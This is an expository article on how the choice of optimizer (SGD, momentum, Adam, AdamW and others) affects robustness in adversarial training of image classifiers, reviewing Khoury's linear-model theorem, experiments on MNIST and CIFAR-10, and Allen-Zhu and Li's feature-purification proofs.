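# Optimizer choice in adversarial training: how SGD, momentum and adaptive methods compare for robustness

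## Adversarial training and the optimizers being compared

Adversarial training (AT) trains neural networks, most often image classifiers, on inputs that an algorithm has altered to make the network err. Changes too small for a person to notice can make an ordinary classifier choose the wrong label, and AT is one of the few defences that stronger attacks have not broken. Like all neural network training, it needs an optimizer, the rule that turns the gradient of the loss into a change in the network's weights. AdamW, which scales the step of each weight separately, is the standard optimizer across deep learning, according to *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025). The default in AT, however, is still stochastic gradient descent (SGD), usually with momentum, as Yan, Huang and colleagues note in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), which compares SGD and AdamW with the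 newer optimizer Muon.

In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) compared optimizers by applying AT to a wide residual network, WRN-34-10, on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. The network trained using SGD with momentum correctly classified 52.2% of the test images under AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, compared with 45.8% for the network trained using AdamW. It is not obvious why the rule for updating weights should affect resistance to altered inputs, or how much of the gap comes from the rule rather than from the learning rate and other settings that go with it.

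*Generalist++* (2025) reports the same pattern. Its method trains separate learners on clean and on perturbed images, so each learner can have its own optimizer. Adam, the predecessor of AdamW, gave the best balance when it trained only the clean-image learner. Moving it to either of the adversarial learners lowered accuracy under AutoAttack.

### The min-max objective and one training step

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote AT as a minimization with a maximization inside it:

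min over θ of E [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ is the network's weights, x is an input, y is its correct label, δ is the perturbation, L is the loss and E is the average over the data. The inner maximum is the largest loss that an allowed perturbation can cause, and training adjusts the weights to make this loss small on average.

A training step starts with a batch of images, often 128. While the weights stay fixed, the inner attack starts at a random point near each image and takes several gradient steps that raise the loss. The network then classifies the altered images, backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and the optimizer uses it to update them. The next batch needs fresh perturbations because the network has changed. With a ten-step attack, each weight update requires about eleven gradient computations instead of one.

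The usual inner attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). For a limit on the change to each pixel value, one step of it is

x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)) )

where α is the step size, the gradient is with respect to the input, and Π clips the result back into the allowed range. So AT contains two optimizations. PGD changes pixels to raise the loss; SGD, Adam or AdamW changes weights to lower it. Only the weight update is at issue in the comparison of optimizers, and a fair test keeps the inner attack the same while the weight update varies.

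Adversarial training computes the weight gradient at the attacked images as if they were ordinary data. Mądry and colleagues justified this with Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient at an exact maximizer of the inner problem gives a descent direction for the whole min-max problem. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold, because common networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Their evidence that the procedure works anyway came from experiments, in which PGD reached nearly the same final loss from many random starting points and the adversarial loss fell steadily over training.

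### Threat models, and how attacks measure robustness

Robustness is defined relative to a threat model, which specifies the allowed perturbations. The threat model uses a norm to measure a perturbation's size and a radius ε to cap it. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single pixel value, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

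A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The most common limit is ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255, which lets every number move by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. Yan and colleagues used it alongside limits of 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. A change spread evenly over the image could move each number by little more than two brightness steps under the ℓ2 limit and by one under the ℓ1 limit. But the ℓ1 limit would also let twelve numbers go from 0 to 1 while the rest stayed the same, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids. Robustness to one kind of change need not carry over to another. When Yan and colleagues used SGD to train a PreActResNet-18, a smaller residual network, against ℓ∞ perturbations only, its best checkpoint kept 45.8% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack and 8.1% under ℓ1 attack.

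Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a named attack within a named threat model. AT usually raises robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, a wide network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with standard training and 87.3% after AT. In the comparison by Pang and colleagues, the AdamW network scored lower on both measures, with 80.7% clean accuracy against 86.1%.

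The choice of attack matters because measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. An image counts as robust if the attack fails to find a harmful perturbation, even when one exists. Mądry and colleagues tested the same network against three attacks, and it scored 56.1% against a single gradient step, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

More PGD steps do not always make the attack stronger. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss it usually maximizes. When a network assigns its chosen class a probability that the computer rounds to exactly 1, the gradient of this loss with respect to the image becomes zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large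 constant has this effect without changing its decisions, so a network can look robust merely because its scores are large.

AutoAttack is their remedy. It combines four attacks:

- APGD-CE, a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that adjusts its own step size;
- APGD-DLR, the same search with a loss built from ratios of score differences, which rescaling the scores cannot change;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that alters the decision;
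- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all four AutoAttack attacks. On one published CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 79.7% under APGD-CE alone and 40.2% under the full suite. AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one of 49 defended networks, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. A weak attack can therefore introduce an error larger than a six-point gap between two optimizers, so results under AutoAttack deserve more weight than results under PGD alone.

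### The update rules

In the table, w is a weight, g is the current gradient of the loss with respect to w, and η is the learning rate. The running averages m and v start at zero, t is the step number, and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. All operations apply to each weight separately.

| Optimizer | Running averages | Weight update |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | none | w ← w − ηg |
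| SGD with momentum | m ← μm + g | w ← w − ηm |
| RMSProp | v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g² | w ← w − ηg / (√v + c) |
| Adam | m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g and v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g² | w ← w − ηm̂ / (√v̂ + c) |
| AdamW | the same as Adam | w ← w − ηm̂ / (√v̂ + c) − ηλw |

Momentum accumulates past gradients, usually with μ = 0.9. At that value, a gradient that stays constant for long enough makes the step ten times as large as in plain SGD, while gradients that keep changing sign mostly cancel.

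RMSProp divides the gradient by its recent typical size. Adam, which Kingma and Ba introduced in *Adam* (2014), combines that division with an average of the gradient. Its default settings are β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and c = 10⁻⁸. The averages of the gradient (m) and the squared gradient (v) start at zero, so they are too small at first, and Adam corrects them to m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v/(1 − β₂ᵗ). The term "adaptive method" covers RMSProp, Adam, AdamW and Adagrad, which divides by the root of the sum of all past squared gradients rather than the root of a recent average.

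If two weights have gradients of 1 and 0.01 on the first step, SGD with η = 0.1 moves them by 0.1 and 0.001, in proportion to their gradients. Momentum takes the same first step because it has no earlier gradients to add. For Adam, m̂ equals g and v̂ equals g² on the first step, so the movement is ηg/(|g| + c). With η = 0.0001, both weights move by 0.0001, equal to within about one part in a million, despite the hundredfold difference in their gradients. RMSProp also evens out the two steps, but because it lacks bias correction, they are about 32 times larger than Adam's when β₂ = 0.999.

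This arithmetic also explains why the learning rates differ so much. Kingma and Ba showed that η roughly caps how far Adam can move any weight in one step, regardless of the scale of the gradients, whereas SGD's step size scales with them. Pang and colleagues accordingly used 0.1 for SGD and 0.0001 for Adam and AdamW. Because η plays a different role in SGD, using the same value for all three would not make the comparison fair.

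### Adam without memory

With β₁, β₂ and c all set to zero, Adam's averages contain only the current gradient, and the update becomes

w ← w − η · g/√(g²) = w − η · sign(g)

This is sign gradient descent, in which every weight moves by exactly η and the gradient determines only the direction. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024) connects it with steepest descent. If a step may change no weight by more than η, then to a first approximation the loss falls fastest when every weight moves the full η in its own downhill direction, which is the sign update. If the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the step instead, the best direction is the negative gradient, as in SGD. PGD under an ℓ∞ limit uses the sign of the gradient for the same reason, but it changes pixels instead of weights and increases the loss.

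Sign descent is much easier to analyse than Adam, so theorists often study it instead. Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023) did so for linear models in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, though they concede that sign-based methods generally do poorly at training deep networks. The two rules behave differently when gradients are noisy. If a weight's gradient alternates between +1 and −1 from batch to batch, sign descent moves the weight back and forth by the full η. In Adam, the alternating gradients mostly cancel in the average m while v stays near 1, so with the default settings each step shrinks to about a twentieth of η.

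Adam's denominator can also distort robustness measurements. In *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking*, van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog (2026) trained small networks with a squared-error loss on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. They trained for ten million steps, far past the point where the networks fitted the data. With Adam's default settings, robustness to PGD appeared late in training. By then, a long period of tiny gradients had reduced v to almost zero, and dividing by its square root produced oversized, unstable steps. Raising c from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ removed both the instability and the apparent robustness. On CIFAR-10, a residual network trained with default Adam had low, noisy accuracy under PGD and almost none under a stronger version of AutoAttack. Training this long is unusual, and none of it was AT, but the experiments show that an optimizer can make PGD fail without making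 a network much harder to attack.

### Coupled and decoupled weight decay

Most training recipes also shrink the weights slightly at every step, which discourages overfitting. The coupled form, or L2 regularization, adds the shrinkage to the gradient before the optimizer uses it:

g ← ∇L(w) + λw

The decoupled form leaves the gradient alone and shrinks the weight directly:

w ← w − (the optimizer's step) − ηλw

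For plain SGD, L2 regularization and decoupled weight decay are identical, since both give w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L(w). *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) points out that they differ once momentum is added, because the coupled L2 term then accumulates in the momentum buffer m. The loss gradient accumulates there too, so the balance between the two terms stays much the same over many steps.

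With Adam the difference is large. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) observed in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* that Adam divides the coupled term λw by √v̂ along with the rest of the update, so weights with large gradients shrink less. Take two weights of equal size whose gradients are typically around 1 and 0.01. Coupled decay pulls the weight with the smaller gradient towards zero roughly a hundred times as hard as the other. AdamW is Adam with decoupled decay, which shrinks both weights at the same rate. In standard image classification, AdamW cut test error by about 15% relative to Adam with coupled decay.

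Loshchilov and Hutter's formula subtracts λw without multiplying it by the learning rate η. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes the factor η, which makes the amount of decay depend on the learning rate. With that version and λ = 0.0005, each step removes 0.005% of a weight at a learning rate of 0.1, and a thousandth of that at 0.0001. Two experiments that report the same weight decay can therefore apply very different amounts.

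### Robust overfitting and the choice of checkpoint

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that during AT, robust accuracy on test images peaks shortly after the first cut in the learning rate and then declines, while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. They named this robust overfitting. It contrasts with standard training, where test accuracy usually improves or holds steady for as long as training continues. On CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy under ten-step PGD peaked at 56.8% and ended at 48.6%. The same decline appeared on three other datasets and under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits, and it exceeded 20 points on ImageNet.

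Researchers therefore report either the last checkpoint or the best one, which is the saved copy of the network with the highest robust accuracy during training. The best checkpoint should be chosen on a separate validation set, since choosing it on the test images inflates the reported accuracy. Rice and colleagues found that plain AT, stopped at its best checkpoint, performed about as well as nearly all the more elaborate methods that had been reported to improve on it.

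The choice of checkpoint can change an optimizer comparison just as much. When Yan and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18 against ℓ∞ perturbations, SGD led AdamW by 6.2 points at the best checkpoints (45.8% to 39.6%) but by only 3.1 points at the last (41.7% to 38.6%), because SGD fell further from its peak.

### Implicit bias

A large network can fit its training data with many settings of its weights. Implicit bias is an optimizer's tendency to reach one of these solutions rather than another, even though the loss does not favour it. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) treats gradient descent and sign descent as forms of steepest descent that use different norms to measure a step.

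The choice of optimizer can affect robustness even in a model with two weights. Suppose the model's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and its only training example has x = (2, 1) and a target of 5. Starting from zero, gradient descent moves the weights in the ratio 2 to 1 and stops at (2, 1). Sign descent with small steps moves both equally and stops near (1.67, 1.67). Both solutions fit the example, but they differ in their sensitivity to input perturbations. An ℓ2 perturbation of size ε can shift the output by up to 2.24ε for gradient descent and 2.36ε for sign descent. For an ℓ1 perturbation of size ε, the order reverses, with maximum shifts of 2ε for gradient descent and 1.67ε for sign descent.

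## 2019: a linear problem where adaptive methods lose robustness

Early work on adversarial training treated the optimizer as a detail. Mądry and colleagues named SGD as the main method for updating the weights and did not compare it with any other. They attributed their results to a network with enough capacity and a strong inner attack. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) noted in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* that Mądry and colleagues had used Adam in their experiments. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also used Adam, on small synthetic datasets, and repeated the tests with SGD only as a check. Both optimizers gave the same trend, but the results varied less between runs with SGD.

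In *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, which first appeared in 2019, Khoury (2020) studied how the choice of optimizer affects robustness and knew of no earlier work on the question. Khoury presented a linear problem in which adaptive methods do far worse than SGD, and proved that adversarial training removes the difference in linear models. In experiments on deep networks, adversarial training did not remove it.

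### The regression problem

The linear problem comes from *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* by Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), which used it to show that adaptive methods can generalize badly. The model multiplies each feature of an example by a weight and adds up the results, and the sign of the sum is the predicted class. Training minimizes the squared difference between the sum and the label, which is +1 or −1. Each example has these features:

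- one feature equal to the label;
- two features that are always 1;
- features that are 1 in this example and 0 in all others. A positive example has one of these and a negative example has five.

Only the first feature helps to classify new examples. The unique features look useful during training because each one occurs in a single example and so matches that example's label perfectly. With 100 positive and 100 negative examples, there are 603 features but only 200 equations, so infinitely many sets of weights fit the data exactly. The optimizer's implicit bias determines which set training finds.

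For SGD, every gradient is a weighted sum of the training examples, so weights that start at zero remain such a sum throughout training. Only one weighted sum of the examples fits the data exactly, and it is the exact fit with the smallest ℓ2 norm. The same argument covers momentum and most other non-adaptive methods. In this problem, the first gradient is 200 times as large for the label feature as for a unique feature, because all 200 examples contribute to the label feature and only one contributes to each unique feature. SGD keeps roughly this proportion until the end of training.

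Adaptive methods remove it, because their first step moves every weight by the same amount, though in different directions. Wilson and colleagues chose the numbers of unique features so that this pattern persists. After a step of size λ, the model's output is 4λ on every positive example and −4λ on every negative one. The remaining errors are proportional to the labels, as they were at the start, so the next gradient is proportional to the first. Every later step moves all the weights by equal amounts, until each has size 1/4 and the outputs match the labels. The proof covers Adam, RMSProp and Adagrad without the small constant in their denominators.

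| Feature | Weight from adaptive methods | Weight from SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the label | 0.25 | 0.985 |
| Always 1 (two features) | 0.25 each | 0.005 each |
| Unique to a positive example (100 features) | 0.25 each | 0.005 each |
| Unique to a negative example (500 features) | −0.25 each | −0.005 each |

The SGD column uses Khoury's version of the formula, which corrects a missing minus sign and a wrong coefficient in the original. The corrections do not change the conclusion.

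### How far each solution can be pushed

In a linear model, an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can change the output by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The largest perturbation that an example can withstand is therefore its output divided by that sum. A new positive example has none of the training examples' unique features, so the adaptive solution gives it an output of 3 × 0.25. The absolute weights sum to 603 × 0.25. For n₊ positive and n₋ negative training examples, the radius is

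3 / (3 + n₊ + 5n₋)

or 3/603 here, about 0.005. The derivation needs slightly more positive than negative examples, because in an exact tie the gradients for the two constant features start at zero. With 101 positive examples the radius is 3/604, which makes no practical difference.

For SGD, the radius on a new positive example is

(15n₊ + 8n₊n₋ − n₋) / (20n₊ + 32n₊n₋ + 4n₋)

which is 0.252 for 100 examples of each class. The corresponding formula for negative examples gives 0.248. An attacker therefore needs a perturbation about fifty times as large as for the adaptive solution. More data widens the difference. Each new training example brings new unique features, and the adaptive solution gives every one of them a full-sized weight that an attacker can exploit. Doubling the training set roughly halves its radius, while the radius for SGD stays near 1/4.

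SGD also does better under ℓ2 perturbations. Its solution has a radius close to 1 for both classes, while the adaptive solution's is 3/√603, or about 0.12. (Khoury's printed formula gives 0.13, because the derivation treats the five unique features of a negative example as one.) The adaptive solution's radius also shrinks towards zero as the data grows, though more slowly than under ℓ∞.

The adaptive solution is less robust to ℓ∞ attacks because they change every feature at once. Their effect depends on the sum of the absolute weights, and the adaptive solution's 603 moderate weights add up to far more than SGD's one large weight and 602 tiny ones. Khoury found this surprising, since one might expect keeping the largest weight small to help against perturbations that keep their largest change small. A small largest weight instead protects against ℓ1 attacks, which are most effective when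 they put the whole change on a single feature. On new positive examples, the adaptive solution has an ℓ1 radius of 3, against about 1 for SGD. Later theory on which norm each optimizer keeps small generalizes this dependence on the threat model.

A model that puts a weight of 1 on the label feature and 0 on everything else is better than either solution. It fits the training data, classifies every new example correctly and has a radius of 1 under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. SGD started at zero cannot reach this model, because its weights are not a weighted sum of the training examples.

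The example is limited as evidence about robustness because the adaptive solution fails even without an attack. A new negative example gets −0.25 from the label feature and +0.5 from the two constant features, so the model labels it positive, as it does every new example. The radius of 0.005 applies only to new positive examples, which the model classifies correctly by default. Too much weight on irrelevant features causes both the poor generalization and the poor robustness, so the example cannot show that an optimizer can damage one without the other. Ma and colleagues later found large differences in robustness between networks with nearly equal clean accuracy, which is better evidence for a separate effect on robustness.

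### Why adversarial training removes the difference in linear models

The results so far are for standard training. For adversarial training under an ℓ2 limit, Khoury proved nearly the opposite, that the choice of optimizer almost never matters in linear regression.

The inner attack has an exact solution in this case. A perturbation of length ε can shift the output by at most ε‖w‖₂, and the worst one shifts it away from the label. The AT loss is therefore

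½ Σᵢ ( |w·xᵢ − yᵢ| + ε‖w‖₂ )²

where the sum runs over the training examples. Under standard training, all exact fits have a loss of zero. With the extra term their losses differ, and shorter weight vectors do better. For ε = 0.5 in the example above, the SGD solution has a total AT loss of about 25 and the adaptive solution one of more than 900. Setting all the weights to zero would give 100. An adaptive method that is minimizing the AT loss therefore has no reason to stop at the solution it reaches in standard training.

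It remains to show that training can stop at only one point. Expanding the square gives the ordinary squared error, a penalty on the squared length of the weights, and the product of the weights' length and the total absolute error. The first two terms alone are ridge regression, which has a unique solution. But the product term is not convex, so on its own it can have several separate minima, and it has a kink wherever the model fits an example exactly.

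Khoury's main theorem is that the whole loss is convex anyway. It is also strictly convex except along at most two line segments. For every ε except one critical value, about 1.007 in the example, the slope on those segments is not zero, so the minimum lies elsewhere and is unique. At the critical value, the minimum may fall on one of the segments, but the smallest change to ε avoids this.

Any optimizer that converges on losses of this kind therefore reaches the same weights, whether or not it is adaptive. The result assumes convergence, so it does not establish how many steps Adam needs or whether Adam converges at a given learning rate.

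In the example, when the two classes are balanced, ℓ2 AT with any radius up to about 1 has its minimum exactly at the weights that SGD finds in standard training. An adaptive method that converges under AT would therefore raise its ℓ∞ robustness radius from 0.005 to about 0.25 and would start to classify new negative examples correctly. With unbalanced classes, the minimum stays at those weights only for smaller radii. If there are twice as many positive as negative examples, Khoury's simpler bound guarantees this up to ε = 2/3, and at radii much above that the minimum is at different weights.

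Khoury left the case of ℓ∞ adversarial training open but thought it unlikely to have a unique solution. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) later proved that, for every attack radius below some threshold, adversarial training selects the solution with the smallest norm among those that fit the training data exactly. This norm is ℓ2 for ℓ2 attacks and ℓ1 for ℓ∞ attacks. The ℓ1 norm favours sparse solutions, in which most weights are zero.

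In the problem of Wilson and colleagues, ℓ∞ AT gives a better result than ℓ2 AT. No feature is larger than 1, so the absolute values of the weights in any exact fit must sum to at least 1. Only the model that uses the label feature alone achieves that minimum. With a small enough radius, ℓ∞ AT therefore leads to this ideal classifier. ℓ2 AT does not, and neither family of optimizers finds it in standard training.

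### The experiments on deep networks

Khoury then compared SGD, SGD with momentum, Adam, RMSProp and Adagrad on two image datasets. The network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, had two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and the network for CIFAR-10 was a ResNet-18. Both networks were small enough to allow a search over settings.

For each optimizer, Khoury trained networks for 100 epochs from the same starting weights, trying different learning rates and, for optimizers that use momentum, three momentum values. Khoury then used the setting that was most robust on 5,000 held-out images for a final run and evaluated the result on the test set. The search took 150 networks, 88 with standard training and only 62 with AT, because each AT run took about ten times as long. The reported results come from another 40 networks, one for each combination of optimizer, dataset, norm and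 type of training. Each combination was run only once, so it is unknown how much the results would vary by chance.

The adversarial training runs used PGD as the inner attack, with ten steps on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST. The perturbation limits on CIFAR-10 were 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 30/255 for ℓ2, and those on MNIST were 0.3 for ℓ∞ and 1.5 for ℓ2. The tests combined PGD at several step sizes and from several random starts with BoundaryAttack++, which uses the network's decisions but not its gradients. An image counted as robust at a given ε only if every attack failed. This is a stricter test than a single PGD run, although it predates AutoAttack.

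Khoury averaged robust accuracy over all radii from zero to a maximum, instead of measuring it at one radius. This average, called the normalized area under the curve, runs from 0 to 1. It suits networks trained without AT, which have no natural radius to test.

| Training and test | SGD | Momentum | Adam | RMSProp | Adagrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard, ℓ∞ | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
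| MNIST, standard, ℓ2 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| MNIST, AT, ℓ∞ | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| MNIST, AT, ℓ2 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10, standard, ℓ∞ | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| CIFAR-10, standard, ℓ2 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10, AT, ℓ∞ | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10, AT, ℓ2 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.47 |

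Without adversarial training, no optimizer was consistently the most robust. On MNIST under ℓ∞ attack, RMSProp was clearly the most robust, with 22% accuracy at ε = 0.2 compared with 7% for Adam, the runner-up. Khoury called this the only notable qualitative difference between optimizers in all the experiments. It also conflicts with the linear example, in which adaptive methods do worst under ℓ∞ attack. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ2 attack, Adagrad was the most robust and SGD with momentum was the least.

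The ranking is more consistent with AT. SGD or SGD with momentum came first in all four comparisons, once in a tie with RMSProp, and Adagrad came last or joint last in all four. The differences in the averaged score are small, but differences at a single radius can be much larger. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the network trained with momentum kept 45% accuracy and the one trained with RMSProp kept 34%. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, accuracy was 91.5% with SGD and 83.5% with Adagrad.

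Khoury concluded that adversarial training reduces the optimizer's influence without eliminating it. The MNIST scores support this, since under ℓ∞ the gap between the best and worst scores fell from 0.11 to 0.05. The CIFAR-10 scores support it less clearly, because the gap was 0.04 in all four rows and shrank only relative to the scores, which adversarial training had raised.

Different learning-rate schedules may also explain part of the 11-point gap on CIFAR-10. On that dataset, Khoury lowered the learning rate for SGD and momentum whenever progress stalled, but describes no such schedule for the adaptive methods. Rice and colleagues found that robust accuracy peaked just after the first learning-rate cut, which suggests that a run without cuts is at a disadvantage. Khoury does not mention weight decay. The experiments are reasonable evidence that networks trained with SGD came out more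 robust under these recipes, but much weaker evidence that the update rule was the reason.

### From the linear theorem to deep networks

In Khoury's experiments, different optimizers produced different deep networks under ℓ2 adversarial training. If the linear theorem applied to deep networks, all optimizers run to convergence would produce the same one. The theorem's assumptions suggest several reasons for the difference.

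The most basic difficulty is that the loss of a deep network is not convex in its weights. This holds even for a deep linear network, which multiplies several layers of weights together with nothing nonlinear between them. Such a network can compute only linear functions, and the inner attack still has an exact solution. But the penalty now applies to the length of the product of the layers, which Khoury points out is far from convex even with two layers. Khoury knew of no technique for analysing the resulting loss. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023), which extended the linear theory, still listed nonlinear models as future work.

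The theorem also assumes convergence, which fails in practice. It describes the solution an optimizer eventually reaches, but the networks were trained for 100 epochs, and PGD only approximated the worst-case perturbations. Two optimizers heading for the same solution could still differ after 100 epochs because one is slower or has a poorly chosen learning rate, in which case better tuning or longer training should narrow the gap. If AT in deep networks has many distinct solutions, the gap could persist however well each optimizer is tuned.

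The experiments cannot separate these possibilities. They also test ℓ2 AT, the case the theorem covers, with only a weak attack. The ℓ2 limit on CIFAR-10 was 0.12, less than a quarter of the 0.5 that Yan and colleagues used. A weaker attack leaves less room for optimizers to differ, so the attack's weakness, rather than the theory, could explain why Khoury found smaller differences between optimizers under ℓ2 than under ℓ∞.

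## 2020: feature purification and the part played by weight decay

Training a linear model can only change how much weight each input feature gets, but a network with a hidden layer also learns its own features. In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) proved for one such network that standard training leaves a small impurity in the hidden weights, which makes the network easy to attack, and that AT removes it. Their training rule includes weight decay, but the proof does not support the common summary that SGD with weight decay achieves feature purification, which would suggest a reason for SGD's advantage over Adam if it were right.

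### Pure features and dense mixtures

Allen-Zhu and Li assume that each input is a sparse sum of hidden features plus noise:

x = Mz + ξ

The d columns of M are the features, which all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The vector z gives the strength of each feature in the input. Only about k of its d entries are non-zero, with k below √d, and each of these has a size between 1/√k and 1 and a random sign. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the entries of z, in which all features count about equally. The noise ξ can be longer than the signal. This model, known as sparse coding, is often used to describe images, text and speech.

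A hidden neuron takes the inner product of its weight vector with the input and passes it on only if it exceeds a threshold. Ideally, each weight vector would match a single feature. After standard training, a typical one instead looks like this, up to scale:

w ≈ Mⱼ + c · Σ (±Mⱼ′)

This is one main feature plus a small, dense mixture of all the others. Each feature in the mixture has the same sign as its contribution to the label.

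Suppose there are 10,000 features, c is 0.01, and an input has ten active features of size 1/√10, or 0.32, with random signs. The mixture typically adds about 0.01 to the neuron's response, because it contributes 0.01 times the sum of ten terms of ±0.32. This is small next to the 0.32 that the main feature adds when present. But the mixture has length 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, so a perturbation of length 0.3 along it adds 0.3, almost as much as the main feature.

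The neurons for all ten active features have much the same mixture in their weights, so the perturbation pushes them all towards the same label. Their shifts add up to about 3, while the network's output on such an input is typically around 1, so the prediction flips. With pure weight vectors, the same perturbation would change each feature by 0.003 and the output by 0.03. The neurons for the other 9,990 features would stay inactive, since 0.003 is far below their thresholds. A linear classifier has no thresholds, so all 10,000 changes would reach its output and add up to 30.

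The value of c here is larger than in the theory, where it is roughly k/d. Allen-Zhu and Li state their main theorems for k = d^0.36, which gives about 28 active features out of 10,000 and a c of about 0.0028. If we ignore constants, a perturbation of length 0.18 then shifts each active neuron by only 0.05, but the 28 shifts add up to 1.4, which is still enough to flip a typical prediction.

Gradient descent creates the mixture because each step moves the weights in a direction that correlates with the label. Every feature contributes to the label, so the average of the inputs, each multiplied by its label, is a dense mixture of all the features. Each step adds a little of this mixture to every neuron. The mixture barely changes the network's response to ordinary inputs, so the loss on them provides almost no gradient to remove it. Even a network that starts with pure features acquires the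 mixture under further standard training. The mixture strongly changes the response to inputs perturbed along it, and AT trains the network on such inputs.

### The two theorems

The network in the proof has two layers and slightly more than d hidden neurons:

f(x) = Σᵢ [ ReLU(⟨wᵢ, x⟩ − b + ρᵢ) − ReLU(−⟨wᵢ, x⟩ − b + ρᵢ) ]

ReLU(u) equals u when u is positive and 0 otherwise, b is the threshold, and ρᵢ is a little random noise that smooths the function for the analysis. Training changes only the hidden weights wᵢ. The output weights stay at 1, and the threshold rises on a fixed schedule. The objective is the average logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))), plus the regularizer

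λ Σᵢ ( ‖wᵢ‖²/2 + ‖wᵢ‖³/3 )

with λ barely larger than 1/d. The squared term is ordinary weight decay. The cubic term imitates the effect of weight decay in a network with batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's inputs. The optimizer is plain gradient descent on the whole training set, without momentum. Allen-Zhu and Li say that the proof extends to SGD at the cost of heavier notation.

The first theorem concerns standard training from small random weights. With high probability, the trained network classifies almost all new inputs correctly, but an ℓ2 perturbation of length 1/k^(0.5+10c₁), where c₁ is a small constant, makes it wrong on almost all of them. The attack doesn't need access to the network, because it moves each input along the dense direction that opposes its label, and that direction depends only on the data. This would explain why perturbations computed for one network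 often fool another. The result holds with unlimited training data and for a number of steps that grows faster than any power of d, so overfitting is not the cause.

In the second theorem, AT starts from the network that standard training produced and runs for about k^(2+c₁)/η steps at learning rate η. The inner attack can be any of a broad class with an ℓ2 radius of up to 1/k^(0.5+c₁). Afterwards, the network is almost always right on inputs perturbed by this attack. If the attack is the fast gradient method, which takes a single gradient step, the network is also robust to every other perturbation of the same radius. The total squared change in the weights during AT is a vanishing fraction of their total squared length.

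The radius in the first theorem is slightly smaller than in the second. For perturbations between the two radii, standard training fails on almost every input, while AT succeeds on almost every input. Allen-Zhu and Li prove a similar pair of results for ℓ∞ perturbations, under an extra condition on M. They also show that models with fixed features, such as linear classifiers and low-degree polynomials, cannot do much better than chance against small ℓ∞ perturbations of the same kind of data. Khoury's theorem that the optimizer hardly matters in linear AT therefore concerns models that cannot become robust in this way.

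### Where weight decay enters the proof

The regularizer multiplies every component of a weight vector by 1 − ηλ(1 + ‖w‖) at each step. The proof tracks each neuron's component along each feature and compares this shrinkage with the amount the loss gradient adds.

| Component of a neuron's weights | Added by the loss gradient per step | Size at which decay balances it | With λ ≈ 1/d |
|---|---|---|---|
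| Main feature | about η/d | 1/(dλ) | about 1 |
| Each feature in the mixture | at most about ηk/d² | k/(d²λ) | about k/d |

These rough magnitudes omit logarithms and small powers of d, but they show that weight decay limits the size of the mixture. This matters because the theorem covers so many steps that a component growing without decay could become large. Decay also shrinks the main feature by the same factor, so the ratio between the two stays near k/d for any λ, and stronger decay shortens the weight vector without making it purer.

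Weight decay also keeps the weights, and hence the network's outputs, from growing too large. The logistic loss therefore always retains some gradient, which Allen-Zhu and Li use to show that standard training keeps replenishing the mixture. Weight decay thus helps them prove that standard training is not robust.

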